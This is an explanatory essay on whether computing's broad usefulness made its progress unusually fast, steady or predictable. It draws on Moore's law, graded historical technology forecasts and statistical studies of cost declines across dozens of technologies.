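# Did computing's wide usefulness make its progress unusually reliable?

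## The claim that wide use made computing's progress reliable

Computers have become faster and cheaper for longer, and by larger factors, than most other products. Since the early 1960s, manufacturers have repeatedly doubled the number of components on a chip, while the price of a calculation has fallen. Engineers, investors and futurists projected these doublings forward, and for several decades their projections were largely right. Most forecasts of rapid change in other fields failed. In his 1989 book *Megamistakes*, the marketing scholar Steven Schnaars named computers as the only industry where dazzling predictions had consistently come true, but he wrote little about why.

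In 2014, Vipul Naik wondered whether computing's record came from the nature of computing or was "just a lucky historical accident". Naik was reviewing the book during contract work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the long-run risks of artificial intelligence. Naik suggested that computing is useful to almost everyone, so a great many organisations had reason to help it progress. Economists use the term "general-purpose technology" for a technology that many industries use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions in those industries. Naik disclaimed any strong view, spent only a few short paragraphs on the idea and offered no data for it.

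### Moore's law

A transistor is a small electrical switch with no moving parts. Computers use very large numbers of them to do arithmetic and hold data. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a single piece of silicon containing many transistors and the other components they need. Manufacturers form all of these in one process instead of making each part separately and wiring them together.

Gordon Moore was running the research laboratories of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker, when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). He argued that a simple chip cost about the same to make however many components it held, so each added component lowered the cost per component. Past a certain point, though, so many chips came out faulty that the cost per component rose again. The number of components that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965, and it had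 been doubling roughly every year. Moore saw no reason for the doubling to stop within ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. He thought this required no new science, writing that "only the engineering effort is needed."

Ten years later, Moore was at Intel, the chip company he had co-founded. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) divided the growth in components per chip since 1959 among its causes. Chips had grown about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely. Together these accounted for a 640-fold increase, but doubling every year would have required an increase of about 65,000-fold. Moore credited the missing factor of roughly 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning better layouts that wasted less of the surface. He thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four, so he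 expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Most people now use "Moore's law" to mean this slower rate.

A quantity that doubles every two years grows by about 41 per cent a year. After *t* years, a quantity that doubles every *T* years has grown by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*T*. Over twenty years, a two-year doubling time therefore gives a factor of 1,024. The original one-year doubling time gives about a million, and the eighteen-month version that became popular in the 1980s gives about ten thousand. A forecaster who assumes eighteen months when the true doubling time is two years will be wrong by a factor of ten after two decades, so when people call the law accurate, it matters a good deal which version they mean.

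### Naik's argument

The argument has four parts. First, many different organisations stood to gain from better computing. Second, this gave them an incentive to pool and share more resources than the backers of an ordinary product would. Third, bold predictions such as Moore's law became guidelines for the industry. Fourth, the improvements came at the back end, in the costs of developing and running things, so consumers' reluctance to change their habits did not delay them.

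Naik worked out some of the economics of broad demand in an earlier essay, *Supply, demand, and technological progress* (2014). Suppose an item costs $10 to make and 30 people will pay $100 for it. The maker earns $2,700, and cutting the production cost to $5 adds only $150, which is hardly worth a research programme. Now suppose 300 people will pay exactly $10. The maker earns nothing from them at the old cost and $1,500 at the new one. The incentive to make a technology cheaper comes from buyers who can't quite afford it. For progress to continue, each lower price must have another such group of buyers just below it, which is more likely when the technology has many uses.

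Wide usefulness helps less when each group of buyers needs different research. Naik's example was the USB flash drive. The challenge was miniaturisation for the largest drives, the price of memory chips for mid-range ones, and packaging and other fixed costs for the smallest. Work on packaging does little for buyers of large drives. Wide usefulness speeds up a technology mainly when one improvement serves everybody, as a better chipmaking process nearly does.

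Ilkka Tuomi argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that advances in chips had been relatively independent of what end users needed, and that supply had set the pace for three decades. Naik would agree about households, since the back-end argument does not depend on what they wanted. The disagreement is over whether the organisations between chip makers and households drove progress with their spending or found uses for whatever the chip makers produced. Part of Tuomi's history supports Naik. Around 1965 the industry faced a rapidly growing number of specialised parts, each of which sold in tiny numbers. The microprocessor, a chip that software can turn to almost any task, let manufacturers spread the cost of one design over many markets, including some that did not exist yet, and left most of the remaining design work to customers.

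Naik gave too little support for the claim that shared benefit led to pooled resources. If everyone gains from better chips, each firm is tempted to let the others pay for them. Somebody has to overcome that temptation, for instance by founding a research consortium through which competing firms pay for research together. There may also have been little deliberate pooling, with chip makers simply spending part of what a wide range of customers paid them on research. Wide use would still matter in that case, but through ordinary sales.

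*Moore's Law@50* (Laws, 2015), a history for the Computer History Museum, describes Moore's forecast as a self-fulfilling prophecy that came true because executives acted on it. That mechanism doesn't require a general-purpose technology. An industry with a single large customer could also adopt a timetable and keep to it, if the targets were achievable. Naik's explanation works only if wide use gave this timetable its authority as a guideline, or at least kept firms funded while they followed it.

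The back-end link is easiest to see in the telephone system. Moore expected in 1965 that integrated circuits would switch telephone calls. A telephone company could put them in its exchanges without permission from its subscribers, who could go on dialling as before. The engineers only had to convince the company that the new equipment was cheaper or better.

### The picture phone

Naik's contrasting case, from the same industry, was AT&T's Picturephone, which let callers see each other. It was a narrow technology, one with a single main use, and its success depended on whether one company's customers wanted it. Most other organisations had no stake in the outcome.

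AT&T introduced an improved model in 1970, starting in Pittsburgh. According to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, company officials predicted 100,000 subscribers nationwide by 1975 and a million by 1980. A year after the launch there were 33 sets in Pittsburgh. By July 1974 there were five, according to an AT&T account quoted in BizTech Magazine (2017). The company had spent about $500 million on development.

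AT&T's account blames the high price, which drove business customers away. A. Michael Noll, an engineer who later did market research for the company, disagreed. NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone* quotes his 1992 judgement that the failure "had little to do with either technology or cost". He thought an ordinary call was enough for most people and that many disliked being on camera. Noll's explanation fits Naik's argument better, since it makes consumers' habits the obstacle. But price also mattered when video calling eventually spread. As Naik pointed out, it spread as a small addition to computers and smartphones that people already owned for other reasons. By then callers paid almost nothing extra to try it.

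Still, the comparison is uneven. AT&T forecast how many people would subscribe to a service, while Moore forecast how many components would fit on a chip. Products often fail to sell while their components keep improving, and this has happened with many computer products. A fairer test would compare sales forecasts for computers with those for other goods, and the improvement of chips with that of other components and materials. A single well-known failure can illustrate Naik's mechanism, but it is weak evidence that narrow technologies in general progress less reliably.

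### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who call computing's progress reliable may mean that predictions about it often came true on time (forecast accuracy), that its yearly improvement varied little around the average (steadiness), or that its average yearly improvement was high (speed of improvement). A technology can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

Fast progress, steady progress and predictable progress are different things. A technology that improves by 41 per cent every year and one that stands still in odd years and doubles in even ones are both about a thousand times better after twenty years, but only the first improves steadily. A technology that improves by a dependable 2 per cent a year is steady and easy to forecast, but slow. In his 1975 paper, Moore predicted a change of pace, and a forecast like that can be accurate even though the progress it describes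 is unsteady.

Confusing these meanings has already led to one dispute in which the two sides were arguing about different claims. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser, then the director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Lila Rieber recount how the futurist Ray Kurzweil answered Tuomi's criticism of Moore's law. Kurzweil compared a computer he had used at MIT in 1967, which cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions per second, with a recent $2,000 machine that ran a billion. If Tuomi were right, Kurzweil wrote, neither could have existed. But Tuomi had disputed that computers improved at a constant exponential rate, meaning by the same percentage every year, not that they had improved enormously. In a Santa Fe Institute working paper, Farmer, Gonzales and colleagues statistically tested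 whether six long-run trends in storing, transmitting and processing information followed a constant exponential rate, and rejected this for all six.

The links in Naik's argument support different meanings of "reliable." More money from more buyers should mainly make progress faster. A broad customer base might also make it steadier, since a slump in one market need not stop the research. An industry guideline should mainly make progress steadier and forecasts more accurate, because firms that are behind schedule try harder and firms that are ahead have less reason to hurry. Naik was puzzled by how predictable computing's progress was, and evidence that wide use made it fast would not show whether wide use also made it predictable.

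### Rival explanations

If Naik is right, technologies with many uses should generally have better records of progress than narrow ones, and spending on shared research should rise with the range of buyers. Progress should also weaken once buyers stop caring about further improvement. In 2014, Naik thought this might already be happening to computing.

One rival explanation is the physics of miniaturisation. Moore noted in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster on the same power per unit of area. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM turned this into a design rule in 1974. Under this rule, known as Dennard scaling, shrinking a transistor and its voltage together makes it faster without raising the power used per unit of chip area. Engineers could therefore make several improvements at once by repeating one kind of change. If that explains computing's reliable progress, the measures that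 depend on shrinking should have improved together, whoever was buying, and their progress should have faltered when shrinking stopped bringing these gains, even if demand was still growing.

Another possible explanation is historical accident, meaning that computing did well because of particular decisions and circumstances that might easily have been different. The University of Minnesota's *Prof. Tom Misa at the Wilson Lecture Series* summarises a lecture in which Misa, a historian, attributed Moore's law to upheavals within the chip industry, three shifts in US federal policy and the rise of industry roadmaps, which are published timetables of technical targets. If this explanation is right, the pace of progress should have changed when policies did. Countries with the same physics and just as much use for computers should have had very different results, and other general-purpose technologies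 should show no common pattern.

The regularity may also come partly from the choice of measure. Tuomi traced how the meaning of Moore's law drifted from the number of components on the cheapest chips in 1965 to the number on the most complex chips in 1975, and later to processor power and to computing power at a fixed price. *It's Time to Redefine Moore's Law Again* (2017) calls the law "a fluid idea whose definition changes over time". If this is the explanation, the regularity should fade when someone fixes a measure in advance and keeps to it. The figures Muehlhauser and Rieber collected show some sign of this. Computations per dollar were still growing exponentially in 2014, but processor clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, had stopped growing exponentially in 2004, and the amount of memory a dollar could buy was growing more slowly than before. Choosing measures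 afterwards can make progress look smoother than it was, but it cannot account for Kurzweil's two machines.

Several of these explanations could be true together. Physics may have made the doublings possible while a wide market paid for them, and their effects are hard to separate in the decades when both conditions held. Cases where only one held are more useful. Steam and electricity served many industries without any component that engineers could keep shrinking. Since the mid-2000s, smaller transistors have no longer brought the old gains in clock speed, while the uses of computing have continued to multiply.

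## How forecasts about computing fared against other forecasts

Naik's account of computing's good forecasting record came from Schnaars, who had reviewed dozens of forecasting studies. These included *Probe of the Future* (1966) by the engineering company TRW, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* (1967) and many pieces from the business press. According to *Flawed Forecasts*, a 1989 Christian Science Monitor review of Schnaars's *Megamistakes*, he concluded that only about 20 per cent of such forecasts proved accurate.

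Schnaars was interested in growing markets, so he mostly checked whether a product had sold as well as forecasters expected by the date they expected. Many of the forecasts he counted as failures were only late. In 1968, when businesses were using about 4,000 fax machines for their letters, one executive predicted that sales would reach 500,000 within a few years. Sales reached nearly 300,000 in 1987, according to the extracts from Schnaars's book in Naik's *Quote dump for Megamistakes*.

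Schnaars supported the computing exception with a handful of quotations and gave no success rate. In 1962 the computer pioneer John Mauchly predicted that businessmen would be carrying personal computers in their pockets by the 1980s. Schnaars called this amazingly accurate because so many people had portable and laptop computers by 1989, though laptops are too large for a pocket. He also credited Thomas Watson of IBM, who in 1968 saw no real limit to the industry's growth, and Robert Noyce of Intel, who in 1973 called the potential uses of microcomputers "almost unlimited". Neither remark included a date or a quantity that could turn out wrong.

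Some of the failed forecasts Schnaars collected were about computing products. In 1984 analysts expected the computerphone, a telephone combined with a personal computer, to become a billion-dollar market within a few years, but it never did. Videotex, which let people consult databases and manage their bank accounts from home, failed in the United States. Computing's record would look worse with these included. The exception he found applies more to computers and their components than to the consumer products built from them, as Naik's argument about back-end improvements would suggest.

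Schnaars thought the accuracy of forecasts depended less on how fast an industry changed than on whether it kept changing in the same direction. Computer prices kept falling, and each fall opened a larger market, while slower industries repeatedly changed direction. He limited the exception to the years before "the slowdown of the mid-1980s". He was judging markets, so the slowdown does not necessarily mean that the technology had stalled.

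Forecasts about computers were not always good either. IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be* summarises a 2004 paper in which Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho examined predictions from the mid-1940s to 1964. They found the forecasts too pessimistic in the 1940s, wildly optimistic in the 1950s and realistic from 1958. Forecasters were apparently as excitable about computers as about everything else, but in Schnaars and Carvalho's view, computer sales grew fast enough to meet their high expectations. The forecasts became realistic several years before Moore published his 1965 article, so his timetable can't explain this early success.

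### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Kahn was a military strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation. In *The Year 2000*, he and Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Unlike Schnaars's quotations, this list gave later researchers a fixed set of forecasts made by the same people, at the same time, in many fields.

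In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges with industrial and academic backgrounds grade each forecast on the list from 1 to 5. Muehlhauser (2016) describes the scale in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*: 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 ("Okay") a good one that had come true, 3 "Not Yet", 4 wrong, and 5 "What were they thinking?" Albright averaged the eight ratings for each forecast and counted it as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45 per cent of the forecasts met that standard.

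Bell Labs' summary of *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) lists nine fields: infrastructure and transportation, health and humans, materials, defence, computers and communication, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. The judges rated about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication as accurate, and no more than about 50 per cent in any other field.

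The sample is small, with a hundred forecasts in nine fields, or about eleven per field. In a field of eleven, 80 per cent means nine correct forecasts, which would leave about 36 correct among the other 89, or 40 per cent. If the 45 successes had fallen at random, a particular field of eleven would have received nine or more of them about once in a hundred tries, but the chance that at least one of the nine fields would do so is nearly one in ten. Albright's result is therefore suggestive by itself, and much more convincing if other people's gradings show the same gap.

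The scoring rule was also stricter than it looks. Seven ratings of "Okay" and one of "Not Yet" average 2.125, so a forecast that seven of the eight judges accepted would count as a failure. The judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true. They agreed most about plainly worded forecasts, such as direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and least about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit. A field could therefore score better just because its forecasts were clearer. But the worst-rated forecasts, which included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining, were also clearly worded.

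Andy Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, later graded the same list alone. He judged that 49 per cent of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25 per cent had come close. This supports Albright's overall figure, but a lenient grader could have passed nearly three-quarters of the list.

Muehlhauser thought Albright's method was reasonable but had reservations about what the scores meant. Nobody had asked other experts in 1967 how likely they considered each innovation, so there was no baseline for telling a bold forecast from an obvious one. "Pervasive business use of computers" was among the four best-rated forecasts, but computers were already an established commercial success by 1967, which made it a much safer forecast than hibernation. If the computing items were generally safer, their high score is weak evidence of how predictable the technology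 was.

It is also unclear how far Kahn and Wiener meant to predict anything. They denied trying to forecast any particular aspect of the future, but they also wrote that responsible people thought each innovation very likely by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95 per cent of cases. Muehlhauser compared this with their separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave odds between one to five and five to one. Odds of five to one mean a probability of about 83 per cent, so they must have thought the hundred innovations on the main list even likelier. Muehlhauser concluded that they were hugely overconfident. On this reading, they were about equally optimistic in every field, and their computing forecasts came closest to being right.

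### Later gradings

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous and robotic technologies were more accurate than most. They used about 300 forecasts and could not explain the difference from their data. Of the nine attributes they tested, only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Their computing result is consistent with Albright's but adds only modest support.

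The most detailed later comparison is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Kott and Perconti, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020. The forecasts came from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book on military technology, publications from an Army planning project and an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted if anybody in a technologically developed country had put it on sale, used it, even experimentally, or built a complete system that had passed its tests. The average score was 0.76.

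| Category of forecast | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Platforms, such as vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in direct view | 0.50 |

Kott and Perconti combined the top three categories into an "informational" group of 38 forecasts, which averaged 0.87, and the other four into a "physical" group of 43, which averaged 0.65. When they counted every score of at least 0.5 as a success, 36 of the 38 informational forecasts and 30 of the 43 physical ones succeeded. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 200 tries. When they required a score above 0.5, the counts fell to 32 and 27, and the probability of a gap that large arising by chance rose to about one in 29. Both probabilities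 are somewhat too low because they chose the grouping after noticing the pattern. But Albright had already reported a similar split in forecasts made a generation earlier, so they did not invent the category to fit their data.

The boundary between the groups is blurred, since guided mortar rounds and guns that find their own targets count as physical although they depend on electronics. The physical group also contains two pairs of opposing forecasts, one about laser weapons and one about electromagnetic guns, and at least one forecast in each pair had to fail. Without these four forecasts, the group's average would still be at most about 0.72, well below 0.87.

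Forecasts about battlefield sensors and jamming equipment did best of all, even though these are narrow technologies bought mainly by armies. This counts against Naik's argument if a technology must itself be widely useful to be predictable, but less so if wide usefulness works through components, because military sensors use chips and software that many other customers pay for. Kott and Perconti called the reasons for the gap "far from obvious" and suspected differences in the nature and maturity of the technologies.

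Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked a larger set of 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, but the study can't settle whether computing was special because it put all technologies in one category. Of the technology forecasts, 37 per cent succeeded, compared with 41 per cent for demographics and 18 per cent for the economy, so technology as a whole was not unusually hard to predict. Mullins found that forecast events were as likely to happen earlier than predicted as later, and Fye and colleagues reported the same. This seems to contradict Schnaars's picture of general over-optimism, but the comparison leaves out events that never happened, and with them the most extravagant forecasts.

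Scores from different studies aren't comparable. For forecasts more than ten years ahead, Fye and colleagues found a success rate of 14 per cent, compared with Kott and Perconti's score of 0.76. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event occurred within 30 per cent of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted date, while Kott and Perconti accepted any date up to 2020 and gave partial credit. Computing can therefore be compared with other fields only within a single study, where the same graders applied the same rule to both.

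Even when forecasts are graded by similar rules, the scores and the number of forecasts counted can vary. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky commissioned the research group Arb to grade old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He explained in *The track record of futurists seems fine* that he wanted thoughtful people whose fame did not depend on having been right. Spicer, in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, later had a language model grade one of Asimov's newspaper articles by much the same rules. The model and Arb gave the same score to seven of the ten predictions that both had identified. The model found between 12 and 17 predictions in the article, depending on the run.

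### Predicting a product and predicting a rate

Most of these forecasts are about whether something will exist by a certain year, while Moore's law is about how fast something will improve. A field's forecasts can be accurate on the first question without being accurate on the second.

Suppose that in 1967 someone predicted a product for the year 2000 that needed computing to become a thousand times cheaper. That takes about ten doublings of price-performance, the amount of computing a dollar buys. The product becomes possible in 1987 if price-performance doubles every two years, and in 1997 if it doubles every three. A judge who only asks whether the product existed by 2000 will count the forecast as correct either way, even though by then the faster rate would have improved price-performance about 93,000-fold and the slower one about 2,000-fold. Very fast progress leaves a wide margin for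 error, so the computing forecasts could have reached their 80 per cent success rate even if the pace of progress was erratic.

A rule tests timing better if it also penalises forecasts that come true too early. Under the 30 per cent rule, a 33-year forecast has to come true within about ten years of the predicted date, so in this example arrival in 1997 would count as a success and arrival in 1987 as a failure. Fye and colleagues used this rule and still found that computing forecasts did better than most. Their finding is the most relevant evidence about timing but statistically the weakest.

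Forecasting methods may account for part of computing's lead. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. In Mullins's sample, forecasters who extrapolated numerical trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for those who relied on expert opinion. Computing has many such trends. None of this research covers developments that nobody forecast, so a field can score well even if its most important inventions came as a surprise. Kott and Perconti regarded this omission as perhaps their study's most serious limitation.

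Albright's explanation was that computers and communications were already becoming cheaper and more capable in 1967, and that these trends continued. He added that falling costs let more people experiment and contribute, which kept the trends going. But a visible trend did not guarantee accurate forecasts. Aircraft had also been getting faster for decades by 1967, yet at most about half of the aerospace forecasts came true. Albright's explanation leaves open why the trends in computing lasted.

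The gradings make it likely that forecasts about computing and other information technologies came true more often than forecasts about most other technologies, among predictions from both the 1960s and the 1990s. The gradings don't show why, because Albright sorted technologies by field, Kott and Perconti sorted them by military function, and neither study compared technologies used in many industries with those used in few. Wide demand, easy miniaturisation or a series of fortunate policies could each have produced the same scores.

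## Measured rates of improvement in computing and narrower technologies

Yearly cost records, unlike graded forecasts, can show whether computing improved more steadily than other technologies or only faster. They give both the average improvement and how much individual years differed from it.

### Progress as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered historical cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, milk, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals. They took whatever records they could find, so the sample does not represent technology as a whole. They then dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, leaving 53.

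Their model uses the natural logarithm of cost, so that a 10 per cent fall counts the same whether a product costs one dollar or a thousand. Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Here *y*(*t*) is the logarithm of cost in year *t*, *μ* is the average yearly change, or drift, and *n*(*t*) is the shock. The shocks average zero, and their standard deviation, *K*, is the volatility. A drift of −0.50 means costs fall by about 39 per cent in an average year. Improvement is faster when the drift is more negative and steadier when the volatility is lower.

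Shocks in this model are permanent. If a shortage pushes up a price this year, next year's improvement starts from the higher price, and the price has no tendency to return to its old trend line. The model's forecasts were more accurate on average than those from a line fitted through the record, especially over short periods.

Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from the last *m* yearly changes and projects it *τ* years ahead. The forecast will go wrong partly because new shocks accumulate. Each has a variance of *K*², so together they contribute *K*²*τ*. The estimated drift will also be slightly off. It is an average of *m* noisy changes, so its variance is *K*²/*m*, and the forecaster repeats the same mistake for *τ* years, which multiplies that variance by *τ*². The expected squared error is therefore

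*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The second term is the larger one whenever the forecast looks further ahead than the record looks back.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting later costs from each year in the records, using only the five preceding changes in cost. They compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts, which reached up to 20 years ahead, with the actual costs. With all the technologies pooled, the errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected, probably because a good or bad year tended to be followed by another of the same kind. Once they allowed for this, the model fitted well.

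The tendency for similar years to cluster is weak evidence against the guideline theory, the idea that Moore's law kept the chip industry on schedule. If chip makers worked harder after falling behind and relaxed after getting ahead, good years should usually have followed bad ones. In the estimates for transistors and for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, the same kind of year instead tended slightly to repeat, though less than in the sample as a whole. Hard disks tended slightly to catch up, but Moore's law isn't about hard disks. The evidence is weak because estimates for single technologies are very rough, and because firms could have kept to a timetable for component size while prices moved for other reasons.

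### Transistors compared with solar panels

Solar panels are a useful comparison because they have one main use, generating electricity, and a long cost record. Transistors had a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24 over 38 years, compared with −0.10 and 0.15 for solar panels over 34 years.

Transistor costs were more erratic than solar panel costs in absolute terms. They fell by 52 per cent in a year one standard deviation better than average, and by 23 per cent in a year one standard deviation worse. For solar panels, the equivalent figures are a fall of 22 per cent and a rise of 5 per cent.

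Suppose a forecaster has data on ten yearly changes and forecasts costs ten years ahead. The bracket in the formula is then 10 + 100/10 = 20, and its square root is about 4.5. Multiplying this by each technology's volatility gives a typical error of 1.07 in the logarithm of transistor costs and 0.67 in the logarithm of solar costs. On this test solar panels are easier to forecast, since the forecast is typically wrong by a factor of 2.0, compared with 2.9 for transistors.

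The result reverses if the forecaster predicts when the cost will reach a particular level. The logarithm of transistor costs falls by 0.50 a year, so an error of 1.07 amounts to about two years, compared with nearly seven years for solar panels. Allowing for the clustering of good and bad years raises these errors to about three and nine years. The accuracy of a predicted date depends on the volatility divided by the size of the drift, and this ratio was 0.48 for transistors and 1.5 for solar panels.

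Fast progress can make up for unsteadiness in this way, as it may have done in the graded forecasts, but it can't make up for forecasting very far ahead from a short record. In this example, doubling the horizon to 20 years triples the squared error.

### Faster technologies were less steady

The table gives Farmer and Lafond's estimates for nine technologies. The last column divides volatility by the size of the drift, so a low number means the technology's progress was steady relative to its speed.

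| Technology | Years of data | Drift | Volatility | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Hard disks | 20 | −0.58 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Acrylic fibre | 13 | −0.10 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Laser diodes | 13 | −0.36 | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| DRAM | 37 | −0.45 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Black-and-white televisions | 22 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 1.1 |
| Solar panels | 34 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
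| Aluminium | 40 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 4 |

Across all 53 technologies, those that improved faster also had more volatile costs. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line in which volatility equals 0.02 plus 0.76 times the size of the drift, and it accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in volatility. They knew of no reason to have expected this relationship, but suggested that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations.

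Transistors were steadier than this pattern suggests. The line predicts a volatility of 0.40 for a technology that improves as fast as transistors did, and theirs was 0.24. Hard disks were also steadier than predicted, at 0.32 against 0.46, but DRAM was slightly less steady, at 0.38 against 0.36. The comparison is a little circular because these three technologies did much to determine the line. Only five of the 53 technologies had a drift larger than 0.12 in size, and transistors, DRAM and hard disks were three of them. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve, which predicts a volatility of about 0.31 for transistors and 0.28 for DRAM. Compared with the curve, transistors look only moderately steady and DRAM looks rather unsteady.

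Computing stands out mainly for how fast it has improved. Acrylic fibre, which goes mostly into clothing and furnishings, improved nearly as steadily as transistors and more steadily than DRAM, relative to how fast each improved. But it became only about 10 per cent cheaper each year.

### How common exponential improvement is

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) found that the costs of 62 technologies generally fell by a roughly constant percentage a year, though some fits were very good and others rather poor. Each record covered between 10 and 39 years. The paper quoted Bill Gates's remark that exponential improvement was rare and that "we've all been spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model," and set out to show that he was wrong. Information technologies improved faster than the rest, but their progress followed the same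 kind of curve.

Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the technologies whose costs were easiest to forecast. Aluminium belongs in this group despite having by far the worst ratio in the table above, because predicting a cost is different from predicting when it will be reached. Aluminium's price hardly changed, so a forecaster who assumed it would stay about the same could not be far wrong. But a forecast of the year in which it would become a fifth cheaper could easily have missed by more than a decade.

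Nagy and colleagues also compared several formulas for predicting costs. One was a generalised Moore's law, in which cost depends only on time. Another was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. This matters for Naik's explanation because, if manufacturers learn by making things, a technology with more customers should become cheaper sooner.

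Wright's law gave only slightly better forecasts than Moore's law, because production of most of these technologies also grew exponentially. Suppose that total production doubles every three years and costs fall by 20 per cent in that time. The fall could be due to the doubling, as in Wright's law, or to the passage of time, as in Moore's law, and we cannot tell from the record which is correct. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found much the same with 51 products. They showed that Wright's law could do clearly better only if the growth of production fluctuated a great deal, which it seldom did. Falling prices may also increase production by attracting buyers.

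War production is a cleaner test of whether demand speeds up progress, because governments at war do not order weapons just because they have become cheaper. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites a study of military products in the Second World War in which accumulated production and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. This suggests that demand can speed up progress. But the demand came from very few customers, so the benefit seems to come from the amount bought rather than the variety of uses. Wide usefulness would then help mainly by increasing sales.

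### Computing before the chip

Most of these records cover no more than a few decades. The longest series on computing is in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007), which compares 253 ways of calculating, from clerks with pencils to the computers of 2006. Nordhaus estimated the cost of a standard set of calculations with each, including the cost of the machine and of running it. Between 1850 and 2006 this cost fell by a factor of about seven trillion after inflation.

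Almost all of the fall in cost came after about 1944. Until then, the cost had dropped by less than 1 per cent a year, which Nordhaus could not statistically distinguish from zero. The early estimates are subject to large errors, but the break is far too big for those errors to explain.

| Period | Average yearly fall in the cost of computing |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 1% |
| 1945–1955 | 36% |
| 1955–1965 | 35% |
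| 1965–1975 | 30% |
| 1975–1985 | 19% |
| 1985–1995 | 52% |
| 1995–2006 | 46% |

These figures are Nordhaus's logarithmic rates converted into ordinary percentages. The cost of computing halved about every three years from 1975 to 1985 and about every eleven months from 1985 to 1995. A forecaster who extended the 1975–1985 trend to 1995 would have expected costs to fall almost ninefold, but they fell about 1,700-fold. Nordhaus could not establish exactly when the earlier slowdown happened or what caused it, and another of his calculations shows a milder slowdown. Either way, computing's progress sped up and slowed down considerably even in the decades that made its reputation.

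The cost of computing was already falling by more than a third each year in the late 1940s, when computers ran on vacuum tubes. That was more than ten years before the first chip and about twenty before Moore's article, so neither the shrinking of components on chips nor the industry's faith in Moore's law can have started the decline.

The period before the war does not fit Naik's argument well. Manufacturers made about 6,700 mechanical calculators in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s, as offices widely adopted them for accounting. Those sales should have provided plenty of money for development, yet the cost of a calculation barely changed. Naik could fairly answer that these machines were narrow, since nearly all the commercial ones could only add. Still, hundreds of thousands of sales to many kinds of businesses were not enough to produce rapid progress until someone found a better way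 to build the machine.

Other long series also show that the pace was not constant. Koh and Magee, who study rates of technological progress, published data in 2006 on how well people could store, transmit and process information, much of it going back to the nineteenth century. They concluded that progress in all three had been roughly exponential. In 2008 they applied the same approach to energy technologies and again found exponential improvement, though at different rates, which suggests that computing and energy differ in how fast they improve rather than in the pattern of improvement.

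*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011), a Santa Fe Institute working paper, reanalyzed Koh and Magee's 2006 data and rejected a constant rate of progress for six measures of information technology. In each case, doubling times had become shorter. The data could not show whether progress had accelerated gradually or in a sudden jump, such as the one Nordhaus found around 1944.

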